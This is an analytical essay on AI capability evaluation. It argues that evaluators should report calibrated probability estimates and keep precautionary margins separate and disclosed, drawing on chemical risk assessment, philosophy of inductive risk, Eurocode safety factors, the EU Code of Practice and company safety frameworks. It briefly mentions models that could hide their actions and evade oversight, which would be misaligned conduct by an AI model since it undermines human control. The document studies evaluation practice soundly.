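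The few available checks gave him some support. One group compared cautious estimates based on animals with the cancer rates observed in people, using about two dozen substances for which there was reasonably good data on both. On average, the two agreed fairly well. The human data came mostly from small groups of fairly healthy workers, so they may have understated the danger to everyone else. Two dozen substances are also a narrow basis for conclusions about thousands, and an average can be right even if the estimates are far too high for some substances and far too low for others.

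#### When the mean is itself extreme

Finkel's most technical argument is about compounding. Many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five had more than that. A figure can therefore be too high for most homes and still be the right average.

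*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of a National Academies expert committee wrote on behalf of several, takes the argument further. Suppose an analyst's median estimate is X, with a standard error of a factor of 10 in either direction. Her mean is then 14X, not far below her 90th percentile of 19X. If the factor is 25, her mean is almost as high as her 95th percentile. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so multiplying several such 95th percentiles would exaggerate the expected risk only slightly.

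This is correct, but it requires enormous uncertainty about every factor. In the earlier example, where each 95th percentile was only twice the median, the mean of the product is about 1.6 times its median. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives a result about 20 times that mean.

The argument also works less well for probabilities, because they cannot exceed 100%. If an evaluator's median for an attacker's chance of success is 20%, her mean cannot be higher than 60%. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chances of success. Long upper tails are therefore more likely to matter for the first three. In any case, an evaluator who thinks a quantity has a long upper tail can report her mean, which takes the tail into account without padding.

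The same National Academies text compares caution about chemicals to catching a plane. A traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take no time or 20 minutes will allow for 20, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting. Allowing 20 minutes is a sensible decision, like the shopkeeper's order for extra bread, but it isn't an estimate of how long the queue will take.

#### Removing one error at a time

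Finkel agreed with the critics on one important point, that caution can distort the ranking of risks. If analysts always assume that somebody lives at the factory fence, their estimates will be nearly right for a factory with close neighbours and far too high for one in a desert. He added that people who use best estimates also make mistakes when they rank uncertain risks, so using best estimates would reduce the problem but not remove it.

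His points about omissions are best understood as arguments for correcting bias. A general safety factor is a poor substitute, because leaving out a route of exposure might halve the estimate for one chemical and hardly change it for another.

His warning against hasty reform is stronger. Suppose the true risk is 10, analysts miss half of it, and they then triple the result to be safe. Their estimate is 15, which is 50% too high. A reformer who removes the tripling but doesn't correct the omission will get 5, which is 50% too low. The error is the same size, but underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

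Finkel described one such case, in which the EPA lowered its official estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of 9. An uncertainty analysis by government researchers suggested that the agency would have had to raise the original, supposedly conservative estimate by a factor of 1.5 to reach a true 95th percentile.

In AI, weak elicitation is the most obvious omission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes attempts to reduce it, including tests in which researchers slightly modify a model's internal workings to see what else it can do. It also concludes that established methods cannot yet give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. An evaluator who stops padding her estimates without allowing for what her tests missed could therefore replace a number that is too high with one that is too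 low.

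## Can an estimate be free of precaution?

An evaluator can keep an estimate separate from a precautionary margin only if she can work out how dangerous a model is without first deciding how much caution is appropriate. Many philosophers of science doubt that she can. Their main argument concerns *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

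### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

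He compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We want to be much surer about the drug. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, one should accept it only when its probability is above 99%. If wrongly accepting it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 80%.

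Statistical conventions do not avoid the problem. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way.

"This model lacks the capability" is a hypothesis of the same kind. An evaluator who rules out a capability once she is 95% sure the model lacks it treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not she has thought about that ratio.

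### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose the batch is 98% likely to be safe. A doctor who vaccinates children might insist on 99.9%, while a vet who vaccinates pet monkeys might be content with 90%. If the scientist accepts the batch as safe, she misleads the doctor. If she rejects it, the vet throws away vaccine he should have used. If she reports 98%, both can make the right choice.

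Jeffrey also considered having the scientist apply the strictest standard that any user might need, which is close to what an evaluator does when she adds a precautionary margin to her estimate. He objected that the result would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. People at an AI company also use the same estimate for decisions with different stakes. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the head of security might be right to protect it against theft, even if the product team is also right not to block biology students' questions.

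Jeffrey was equally critical of the minimax rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald had proved that, under weak conditions, someone who follows this rule acts as if she held the least favourable beliefs possible. Jeffrey pointed out that which beliefs are least favourable depends on what a person values, so two people with different fears would have to hold different beliefs about the world. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but only in choosing how to act.

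Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for this was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

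Rudner's point is correct, but it matters less for padding than it seems to, because values can affect how much work goes into an estimate without pushing the estimate up or down. Suppose an evaluator's probability is 10%, and she expects that another month of work would lower it to 5% (with a two-thirds chance) or raise it to 20% (with a one-third chance). If the company acts only above 30%, the extra month can't change the decision. If it acts above 15%, the month might be worth doing. Her decision to stop or continue therefore depends on the stakes. But neither threshold is a reason to report 20% now, because the two possible results, weighted by their chances, still average 10%.

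### Levi and the aims of inquiry

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that they need to make ethical judgements to do so. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains Levi's view that a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, and so without choosing to act on it. In Levi's view, a scientist who is committed to the "canons of inference", the shared rules for judging evidence, doesn't need to make any further value judgements.

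Audi applied this to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until there are more tests, because believing something is different from risking lives on it. *Values in Science*, by Douglas, describes how later philosophers built on Levi's idea by separating values that serve knowledge, such as simplicity and explanatory power, from social and ethical ones. Critics doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds.

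Levi's approach would suit AI evaluation best if evaluators had agreed standards for how much testing is enough. They don't yet, so each team has to decide for itself. If an industry body set a standard of, say, 95% confidence, that would still be a value judgement, but it would be made once and in public rather than separately for each model.

Acceptance also loses information. Audi mentions the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, someone who accepts anything at least 99.9% likely will believe that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one must win. Similarly, suppose a company rules out a capability in 20 models, each time with exactly 95% confidence. It has accepted that none of them has the capability, but if the cases are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

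### Choices made before the result

The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats, and found room for value judgements in the methods, the data and the interpretation.

The data came from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists counted tumours on slides of rat livers, and other experts re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

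A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will report few false tumours but miss some real ones, and regulators may then allow too much pollution. One who calls them all cancerous makes the opposite error. Douglas argued that pathologists who can foresee these consequences should weigh them. She accepted that hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists can help, but this could not fully work here because the two higher doses caused liver damage visible on the slides.

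The results were also hard to interpret because each dose group had only about 50 rats. If a low dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, the chance of seeing no extra cancers in a group of 50 would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The study therefore could not show whether dioxins have a safe dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times as high as those in countries, such as the United States, that assumed there is none.

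AI evaluators face the same ambiguity when a model fails all 50 attempts at a task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, but an attacker who could make 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Not all of these judgements reflect values. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker examined the philosopher Eric Winsberg's claim that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities that climate models produce. Modellers make many choices that the evidence does not settle, and after decades nobody can trace the effect of each one. Parker objected that modellers often make these choices for practical reasons, such as adding one process before another because they already have the computer code. Similarly, an AI evaluator might use an old benchmark because it is already set up. That choice could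 distort her estimate, but she would not have made it out of caution.

### Hedged statements and coarse categories

The philosopher Gregor Betz argued that Rudner and Douglas had overlooked a simple solution. His paper *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists who advise governments do not have to choose between plain claims such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". They can give a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that something is possible. In his view, if they weaken a claim far enough, it becomes as certain as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia, and no significant risk of error remains.

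His model was the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. When they understand a process well, they should report a full probability distribution. When they know less, they should report a range, an order of magnitude or only the direction of a change, and when they know very little, they should say so.

Douglas had also answered this, in a passage Betz quotes, by arguing that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that a scientist who decides it is accurate enough has judged that the remaining error does not matter. Betz replied that some statements are so weak that doubt about them has no practical importance.

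This solution would make AI evaluators' reports much less informative. One of Betz's safe statements is "We have not been able to refute" a hypothesis, which is close to "we could not rule it out" and gives readers as little information about the probability of danger. An executive would learn far more from a range such as "between 5% and 20%", but the range could be wrong.

Betz's critics also dispute his example. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims for its readers. The philosopher Katie Steele made a related point about reporting scales in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). She argued that Rudner's conclusion holds for advisers because they have to fit their beliefs to a standard form that may be too coarse to express them.

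On the IPCC's scale, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "likely" means 66% to 100%. If an evaluator estimates a probability between 60% and 75%, neither term fits. She may overstate the danger by choosing "likely" or understate it by choosing "about as likely as not", and she cannot determine from the evidence which mistake is worse.

Parker rightly sees an advantage in coarse categories, because a small distortion often leaves the category unchanged. Suppose a company divides probabilities into three equal bands, and an evaluator quietly adds 5 percentage points to each probability before reporting it. If she reported percentages, nearly every report would change. With three bands, only about one report in ten changes (if her beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%), but that report moves up a whole band. That report is also likely to concern a model close to a capability threshold,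 where the verdict matters most.

### Five choices in a capability evaluation

These arguments apply to different parts of an evaluation. An evaluator can report the effects of some choices as uncertainty, but can only disclose the other choices.

| Choice | How caution can enter | Can she report it as uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat to model | She picks the most capable attacker | No, because it sets the question |
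| How long to elicit | She works longest on the dangers she fears most | Partly |
| Which failed runs to exclude | She drops failures that make the model look weak | Yes, by giving the score under each rule |
| When to stop testing | She stops at the first success | Yes, if she reports the rule and every run |
| Which verdict category to use | She rounds borderline cases up | Yes, by adding the probability |

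Even defenders of value-free science agree that values help decide what scientists study. An evaluator chooses which threat to test for, such as a model helping expert teams rather than novices. A probability can't express that choice, so the evaluator has to name the scenario.

Suppose a model's score is 30% after 10 hours of elicitation (work on prompts and tools), 38% after 20 hours and 42% after 40 hours. The second doubling of effort added half as much as the first. If the gains keep halving with each doubling, the score will level off at 46%, and the evaluator can report the extra 4 points as a bias correction with a range around it. Her decision to stop at 40 hours depends partly on the stakes. She also can't predict from the curve whether somebody will invent a better technique next month, so her estimate of the uncertainty rests partly on judgement.

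A model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and fails in 50, and the software crashes in the other 20. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, 37.5% if she excludes them and 50% if she counts them as successes. She can publish all three figures and say which she finds most plausible. If it is unclear whether some runs crashed or failed, colleagues who do not know the model's score could classify them.

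If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and an evaluator always stops testing at the first success, the success rate she observes will average about 40%. She will see a success within four attempts more than half the time, and these short tests pull the average up. The bias disappears if she pools many such tests and divides total successes by total attempts. Readers can make this correction only if she reports her stopping rule.

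A company's policy may require a category, such as "crossed" or "not crossed". The evaluator can't choose one without the kind of value judgment Steele describes, but she can report her estimate, such as "60% to 75%", beside it.

Choices that evaluators inherit or don't notice are harder to deal with. The IPCC's experts faced this problem with climate models. For each emissions scenario in their 2007 report, they gave a range for future warming from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. For an average of 3°C, the range is 1.8°C to 4.8°C. They called this range only "likely", although several individual studies had given narrower ranges a probability of 90%. They widened the range because they knew the studies had left things out, so the extra width belongs in the estimate. Evaluators who distrust their benchmarks can do the same. If they don't know whether the benchmarks overstate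 or understate capability, they have a reason to widen their range but not to raise its centre.

### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. In 1983 the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessors identify a hazard, estimate how harm varies with dose and how much people are exposed, and combine the results into a description of the risk. Risk managers decide what to do about it, considering costs, law and politics. The council wanted agencies to keep the two activities conceptually distinct but did not recommend giving them to separate organisations.

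The council acknowledged that assessment could involve policy as well as science, because assessors had to choose between several plausible assumptions where the evidence ran out. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended written guidelines so that assessors would not choose a different assumption each time to suit the decision.

Critics objected that such default assumptions carry policy into the science. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the EPA for assuming that almost every cancer-causing substance is dangerous at any dose. It calls the assumption understandable when the agency was new and scientists knew little, but not decades later. Douglas agrees with the critics that the choice of assumption is not purely scientific, but considers it legitimate to weigh public health when making it.

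A written default at least reveals the policy, but a number based on it may not be a calibrated estimate. Suppose a chemical at its current level causes 20 cancers per million people if there is no safe dose, and none if there is. An assessor who applies the cautious default will report 20. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that no safe dose exists, her mean estimate is 6 per million. She could report all these numbers, and the agency could still regulate as if the answer were 20. The 30% would be a rough judgement, but readers could challenge it.

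Anthropic treats Mythos 5 by default as having CB-1 capabilities. If evaluators based a probability estimate on that default, they would cause the problem the critics describe.

### How much separation is possible

An estimate cannot be completely free of precaution, because evaluators' values influence which threats they study and how hard they look. But an evaluator can still avoid raising her estimate out of fear of missing a dangerous capability, and she can report most of the choices that would otherwise hide that fear.

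Many defenders of value-free science ask only that scientists come as close to it as they can. Betz treats it as an ideal to approach, and *Inductive risk* defines it as a duty to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". Rudner wanted scientists to become precise about the value judgements they make, because judgements made unconsciously leave part of the scientific method out of control. His argument therefore supports disclosing a precautionary margin rather than padding the estimate without saying so.

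Douglas has a stronger reason for letting values influence estimates. People trust scientists and act on what they say, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and knows that the executive ignores anything below 20%. If writing only "10%" seems irresponsible, she can write "10%, and I think that is high enough to act on". This warns him as clearly as a padded number would, and he can question her judgement that the risk is high enough to act on separately from her reading of the evidence.

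Evaluators cannot disclose choices they have not noticed. Other people may notice them, especially people with different interests. The disagreements over the dioxin slides became visible only because groups working for Dow, the EPA and the paper industry had all examined the same livers.

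## Where to put the margin

A company whose evaluators report calibrated estimates still has to be cautious somewhere. Suppose its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that would solve at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Its evaluators estimate that a new model would solve 52%, and the company wants a margin of 10 percentage points. It could put the margin in four places:

- *Inside the estimate.* The evaluators report 62%.
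- *In a lower capability threshold.* The policy requires stronger safeguards from 50%.
- *In an early-warning level.* The threshold stays at 60%, but evaluators run more tests on any model above 50%.
- *In stronger safeguards.* The threshold stays at 60%, but engineers build the safeguards for a model 10 points more capable than the estimate.

The first two lead to the same decision about this model, since a known amount of padding has the same effect as a lower threshold. The third leads to more testing. The fourth gives this model no extra protection, because 52% is below the threshold.

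| Place | Who sets the margin | Who can see it | How people revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The evaluator, often alone | Usually nobody else | Others can't, because they don't know its size |
| Capability threshold | Executives, a board or a regulator | Anyone who reads the policy, if it explains the threshold | They issue a new version of the policy |
| Early-warning level | The staff who plan the tests | Company staff, and outsiders if the company publishes it | They move the level as progress speeds up or slows down |
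| Safeguards | The executive in charge of safeguards | Users notice blocked requests, but the details are often secret | They tighten or loosen the safeguards as they learn about attacks and false alarms |

A lower threshold can hide a margin too. If the policy lists only the 50% threshold, readers can't tell whether the company thinks the danger begins there or at 60%, so the policy needs to include both numbers.

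An early-warning level is the cheapest place for a margin when more testing can settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards cost $10 million, and a dangerous model would cause $100 million of damage without them. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million, and installing safeguards at once costs $10 million. If a further test costs $1 million and is always right, testing first has an expected cost of $1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million. But if the test misses half of all dangerous models, the expected cost of testing first rises to $12 million, and installing safeguards at once is cheaper.

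The gap between the early-warning level and the threshold should depend on how fast models improve. If scores rise by 4 points a month and the company tests every three months, it should expect a rise of 12 points between tests. If that rise has a standard deviation of 5 points and follows a normal distribution, a gap of about 20 points will give warning 95% of the time. Of those 20 points, 12 are a forecast, which the company can check against later scores, and the other 8 are a precautionary margin.

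Stronger safeguards make sense when a danger would be especially severe or when protections might fail. But they don't help if the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold and never installs them.

### Loads and safety factors

Structural engineers keep the estimate and the margin separate. Under the Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, an engineer works out the loads on a building and then multiplies them by safety factors, usually 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the floors, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as snow. Standards bodies set these factors, so an engineer doesn't have to decide how cautious to be on each project.

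Engineers can apply another multiplier that depends on how bad a collapse would be, without changing their estimate of the snow load. It is 0.9 for a farm building that people seldom enter and 1.1 for a grandstand. If the estimated snow load on both roofs is 100 kg per square metre, the farm building has to withstand 100 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 135 kg per square metre and the grandstand 165 kg.

The snow load is itself a cautious figure, with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. The standard defines it by that probability and engineers know what it means, so the caution is not padding.

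AI companies can copy this layout but not the numbers. Engineers chose their factors after decades of experience with buildings and materials, and AI evaluators have no comparable experience.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, also separates estimation from acceptance. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter* for the developers of the most advanced models, and expected there to be about 5 to 15 such developers.

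Under Commitment 3, companies estimate the probability and severity of each kind of large-scale harm. They can give a probability distribution, or a range such as "X–Y%" for the probability and another for the damage in euros. They can also just write "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore follow the Code without giving any number that others could later check for calibration.

The margin enters at the next stage. Under Measure 4.1, companies decide whether a risk is acceptable by applying their criteria with a "safety margin". The margin has to suit the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

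- the sources of the risk, for example if the model improves after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if elicitation was weak or similar assessments have been inaccurate;
- the safeguards, for example if attackers get around them.

Measure 4.1 rightly puts the margin in the decision, but its second item mixes the margin with bias correction. In the earlier hacking example, a model scores 40% and better elicitation usually adds 10 points. One company corrects its estimate to 50% and adds no margin for elicitation. Another leaves the estimate at 40% and adds a margin of 10 points. A third does both and treats the model as if it had scored 60%. All three could argue that they followed Measure 4.1, but their estimates are not comparable, and the third has counted the same problem twice. Companies could avoid this by correcting the estimate for the average shortfall and using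 the margin only for the remaining uncertainty.

Regulators can learn much more about the margin than the public can. Before releasing a model, a company prepares a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, details the safety margins and describes what would invalidate that reasoning. The public gets at most a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and the Code does not specifically require the summary to include the margin. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines the reasoning.

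Measure 1.1 is the most promising part of the Code for calibration. Companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. If a company wrote that this was 10% likely within three months, 50% within eight and 90% within twenty, it would learn within two years how good the forecast was. A bare range of "three to twenty months" would be harder to grade because it omits how likely the date is to fall inside it. The company also decides when its model has reached the next tier, so it could make a forecast look better by delaying or hurrying that decision.

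Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they are bound by the Act either way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers give companies a stronger reason to document their margins, but may also make them reluctant to write down a high probability of harm.

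### What the companies do

Of the three leading American developers, Google has the most explicit early-warning system. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each level, meant to warn staff that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold is only marginally below the critical level, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google calls the gap a "safety buffer" but gives no number for it.

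Google can move an alert threshold in either direction. If models are improving too fast for the buffer, staff can test more often or adjust the threshold. If a model reaches the alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, they may update the threshold instead of adding safeguards. This is reasonable, since an alert that every model triggers is useless, but it also lets the company move the threshold just when it has become inconvenient. Outsiders could judge such a change only if Google published both levels and its reasons.

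The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical ones. The tracked level for weapons covers a different outcome, attacks that cause "significant but not severe" harm, so it is not a margin below the critical level. Another tracked level covers models that could hide their actions and evade basic oversight. It applies when Google "cannot rule out" that such a model would significantly undermine human control, so the caution lies in the burden of proof. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons.

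Anthropic puts its caution mostly in the wording of its thresholds. Its policy, which took effect in July and was still listed as current in December, has four thresholds and no alert levels below them. One threshold sets a low bar for concern by covering AI systems for which it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, which is a high bar for reassurance. Both wordings add caution, but without numbers nobody can tell how much. For automated AI research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger milder measures.

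OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, so the lower level gives some warning of the higher one. In June 2025, as its models approached "High" in biology, OpenAI described how it was already strengthening safeguards and expanding testing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that relates its practices to the EU Code and California's law, but the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

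The companies also differ in how they treat competitors. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This can be a good reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Anthropic separates the decision to accept a risk from the assessment of the model more clearly. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

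### Thresholds based on expected harm

Companies word their thresholds differently, so their margins are hard to compare. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues proposed that companies adopt common minimum thresholds, which they would base on expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the average harm, much as Murray and colleagues did. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results across types of attack to get the harm due to AI. Finally, they multiply this by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 if anyone can download the model.

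For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which California's law counts an incident as catastrophic. To stay below that threshold, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total from many small incidents.

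Several of the inputs are still guesses:

- *The effect of restricting access.* The multipliers are the researchers' own judgements. Measuring them would require data on how often attackers pass identity checks, defeat safeguards, take over accounts or steal the model.
- *The baseline for each type of attack.* The researchers chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the damage so that they added up to $500 billion.
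- *AI's effect on attacks.* The researchers want controlled tests, expert estimates and evidence of past misuse to replace their own figures.
- *AI's help to defenders.* The calculation sets this to zero.

The last assumption is a margin inside the estimate, but the researchers declared it and showed its effect. If AI-assisted defence cancelled half the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall from $68 billion to $43 billion. The researchers also gave single figures instead of distributions, so their calculation can't show how likely the harm is to exceed the $1 billion reference.

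The researchers had too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons, so they assigned no values to the number of attacks or casualties. Existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with stabilising or spreading a biological agent. For automated AI research, they would use the rate of progress instead of expected harm.

Their lowest cyber threshold, which does not depend on the dollar figures, would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten, in a later evaluation than the one Epoch AI cited. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a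 single success is always enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The number of attempts therefore acts as a margin, which is a good reason to fix it in advance, as they propose.

Expected harm would give companies a common unit and let a regulator put the margin in one public number, the yearly harm it will accept. But until somebody measures the inputs, a company could reach almost any answer by choosing convenient values. For now, the method is most useful for identifying what to measure.

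### A specimen report

A company can report an estimate and a margin separately without waiting for those measurements. This is how it might look for an invented model called Heron-2:

| Entry | Report on Heron-2 |
|---|---|
| Question | How often would Heron-2 complete a simulated attack on a company network, with good elicitation and no refusals? |
| Capability threshold | A true success rate of 20% |
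| Raw result | 12 successes in 100 attempts |
| Bias corrections | Plus 6 points for weak elicitation, the average gain with eight earlier models; minus 2 points because parts of the solution were online |
| Distribution of the true success rate | Below 10%: 20% likely; 10% to 20%: 55%; 20% to 30%: 20%; above 30%: 5% |
| Quantities reported | Mean success rate: 16%. Probability that Heron-2 has reached the capability threshold: 25% |
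| Author of the estimate | Head of evaluations, 2 November |
| Decision threshold | Strengthen safeguards if the probability is above 10% |
| Precautionary margin | 40 percentage points, from 50% down to 10% |
| Reason for the margin | Missing a dangerous model would cost about nine times as much as unnecessary safeguards |
| Who set the margin | Chief risk officer, 1 September, before testing began |
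| Decision | Strengthen safeguards before release |
| Next review | After 200 more attempts, or in six months |

The 25% is the sum of the probabilities for the two highest ranges. If both errors are equally bad, the company should act only when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. With a penalty ratio of 9 to 1, it should act at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Because 25% falls between these thresholds, the margin decided the outcome, and anyone who reads the report can see this.

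As Jeffrey recommended, other people can apply their own thresholds to the same estimate. A security team that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as an unnecessary protection should act at a probability of 1%. An evaluator who padded her estimate with the 9 to 1 ratio would have reported 75%, leaving the security team to guess what she believed. If further tests cut the probability to 8%, the company can relax the safeguards without anyone becoming less cautious.

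The head of evaluations and the chief risk officer are different people because an evaluator who knows that a colleague is responsible for the margin has less reason to add her own. The EU Code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products, and that staff incentives should encourage "an unbiased assessment".

### Bargaining and selective quotation

Managers can argue about a margin if they can see it. A product team in a hurry to release Heron-2 might press the chief risk officer to raise the decision threshold from 10% to 30%, but would find it harder to dispute a reported probability of 75%. Canada's budgets give some support to this worry, since ministers would have resisted a larger declared reserve, while the hidden one grew unnoticed.

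But managers can bargain over a hidden margin too. They can ask the evaluator to think again, or give the next model to somebody less cautious, and outsiders will never learn that the margin has shrunk. If the chief risk officer raises a published threshold to 30%, outsiders can see who changed it and when.

Companies can make bargaining over the margin harder by setting it before they have results and applying changes only to later models. They can also require approval from someone with no stake in the release. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes a record of them. Five versions still took effect between February and July 2026, so the policy has not been hard to change, but outsiders can compare the versions. Britain went further by inviting auditors to review its quarter-point adjustment. At a company where nobody independent can object, a visible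 margin may well shrink under pressure, which weakens the case for separating it from the estimate.

The other objection is that readers will quote only the lower number. A company could announce that Heron-2 has "only a 25% chance" of having reached the threshold without mentioning that the company acts at a 10% chance. The public summaries under the EU Code allow this omission.

Padding an estimate does little to prevent selective quotation. Readers can drop the explanation for a high number as easily as for a low one, as British officials did with the worst-case estimates of Iraq's weapons. It would be better to put the estimate and the probability that triggers action in one sentence: "There is a 25% chance that Heron-2 has reached the threshold, and we strengthen safeguards at 10%." Someone who quotes only the first half will omit the company's reason for acting but still pass on an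 honest estimate.

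## How to check and reward calibrated estimates

The report on Heron-2 puts the estimate and the margin on separate lines, but the head of evaluations could still pad the 25% estimate. She needs a reason to state what she believes, and other people need a way to check it.

### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared-error penalty from the earlier calculations: (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. An evaluator who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected penalty of

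p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her choice of r doesn't affect the last term. The term (r − p)² is zero when she reports p and positive otherwise, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports her true belief. If she believes the probability is 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10%, 0.13 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) distinguishes proper scoring rules, under which no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, from strictly proper rules, under which every other report has a lower expected reward. A fixed salary is proper but not strictly proper, since all reports earn the same. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it gives the evaluator a reason to be honest.

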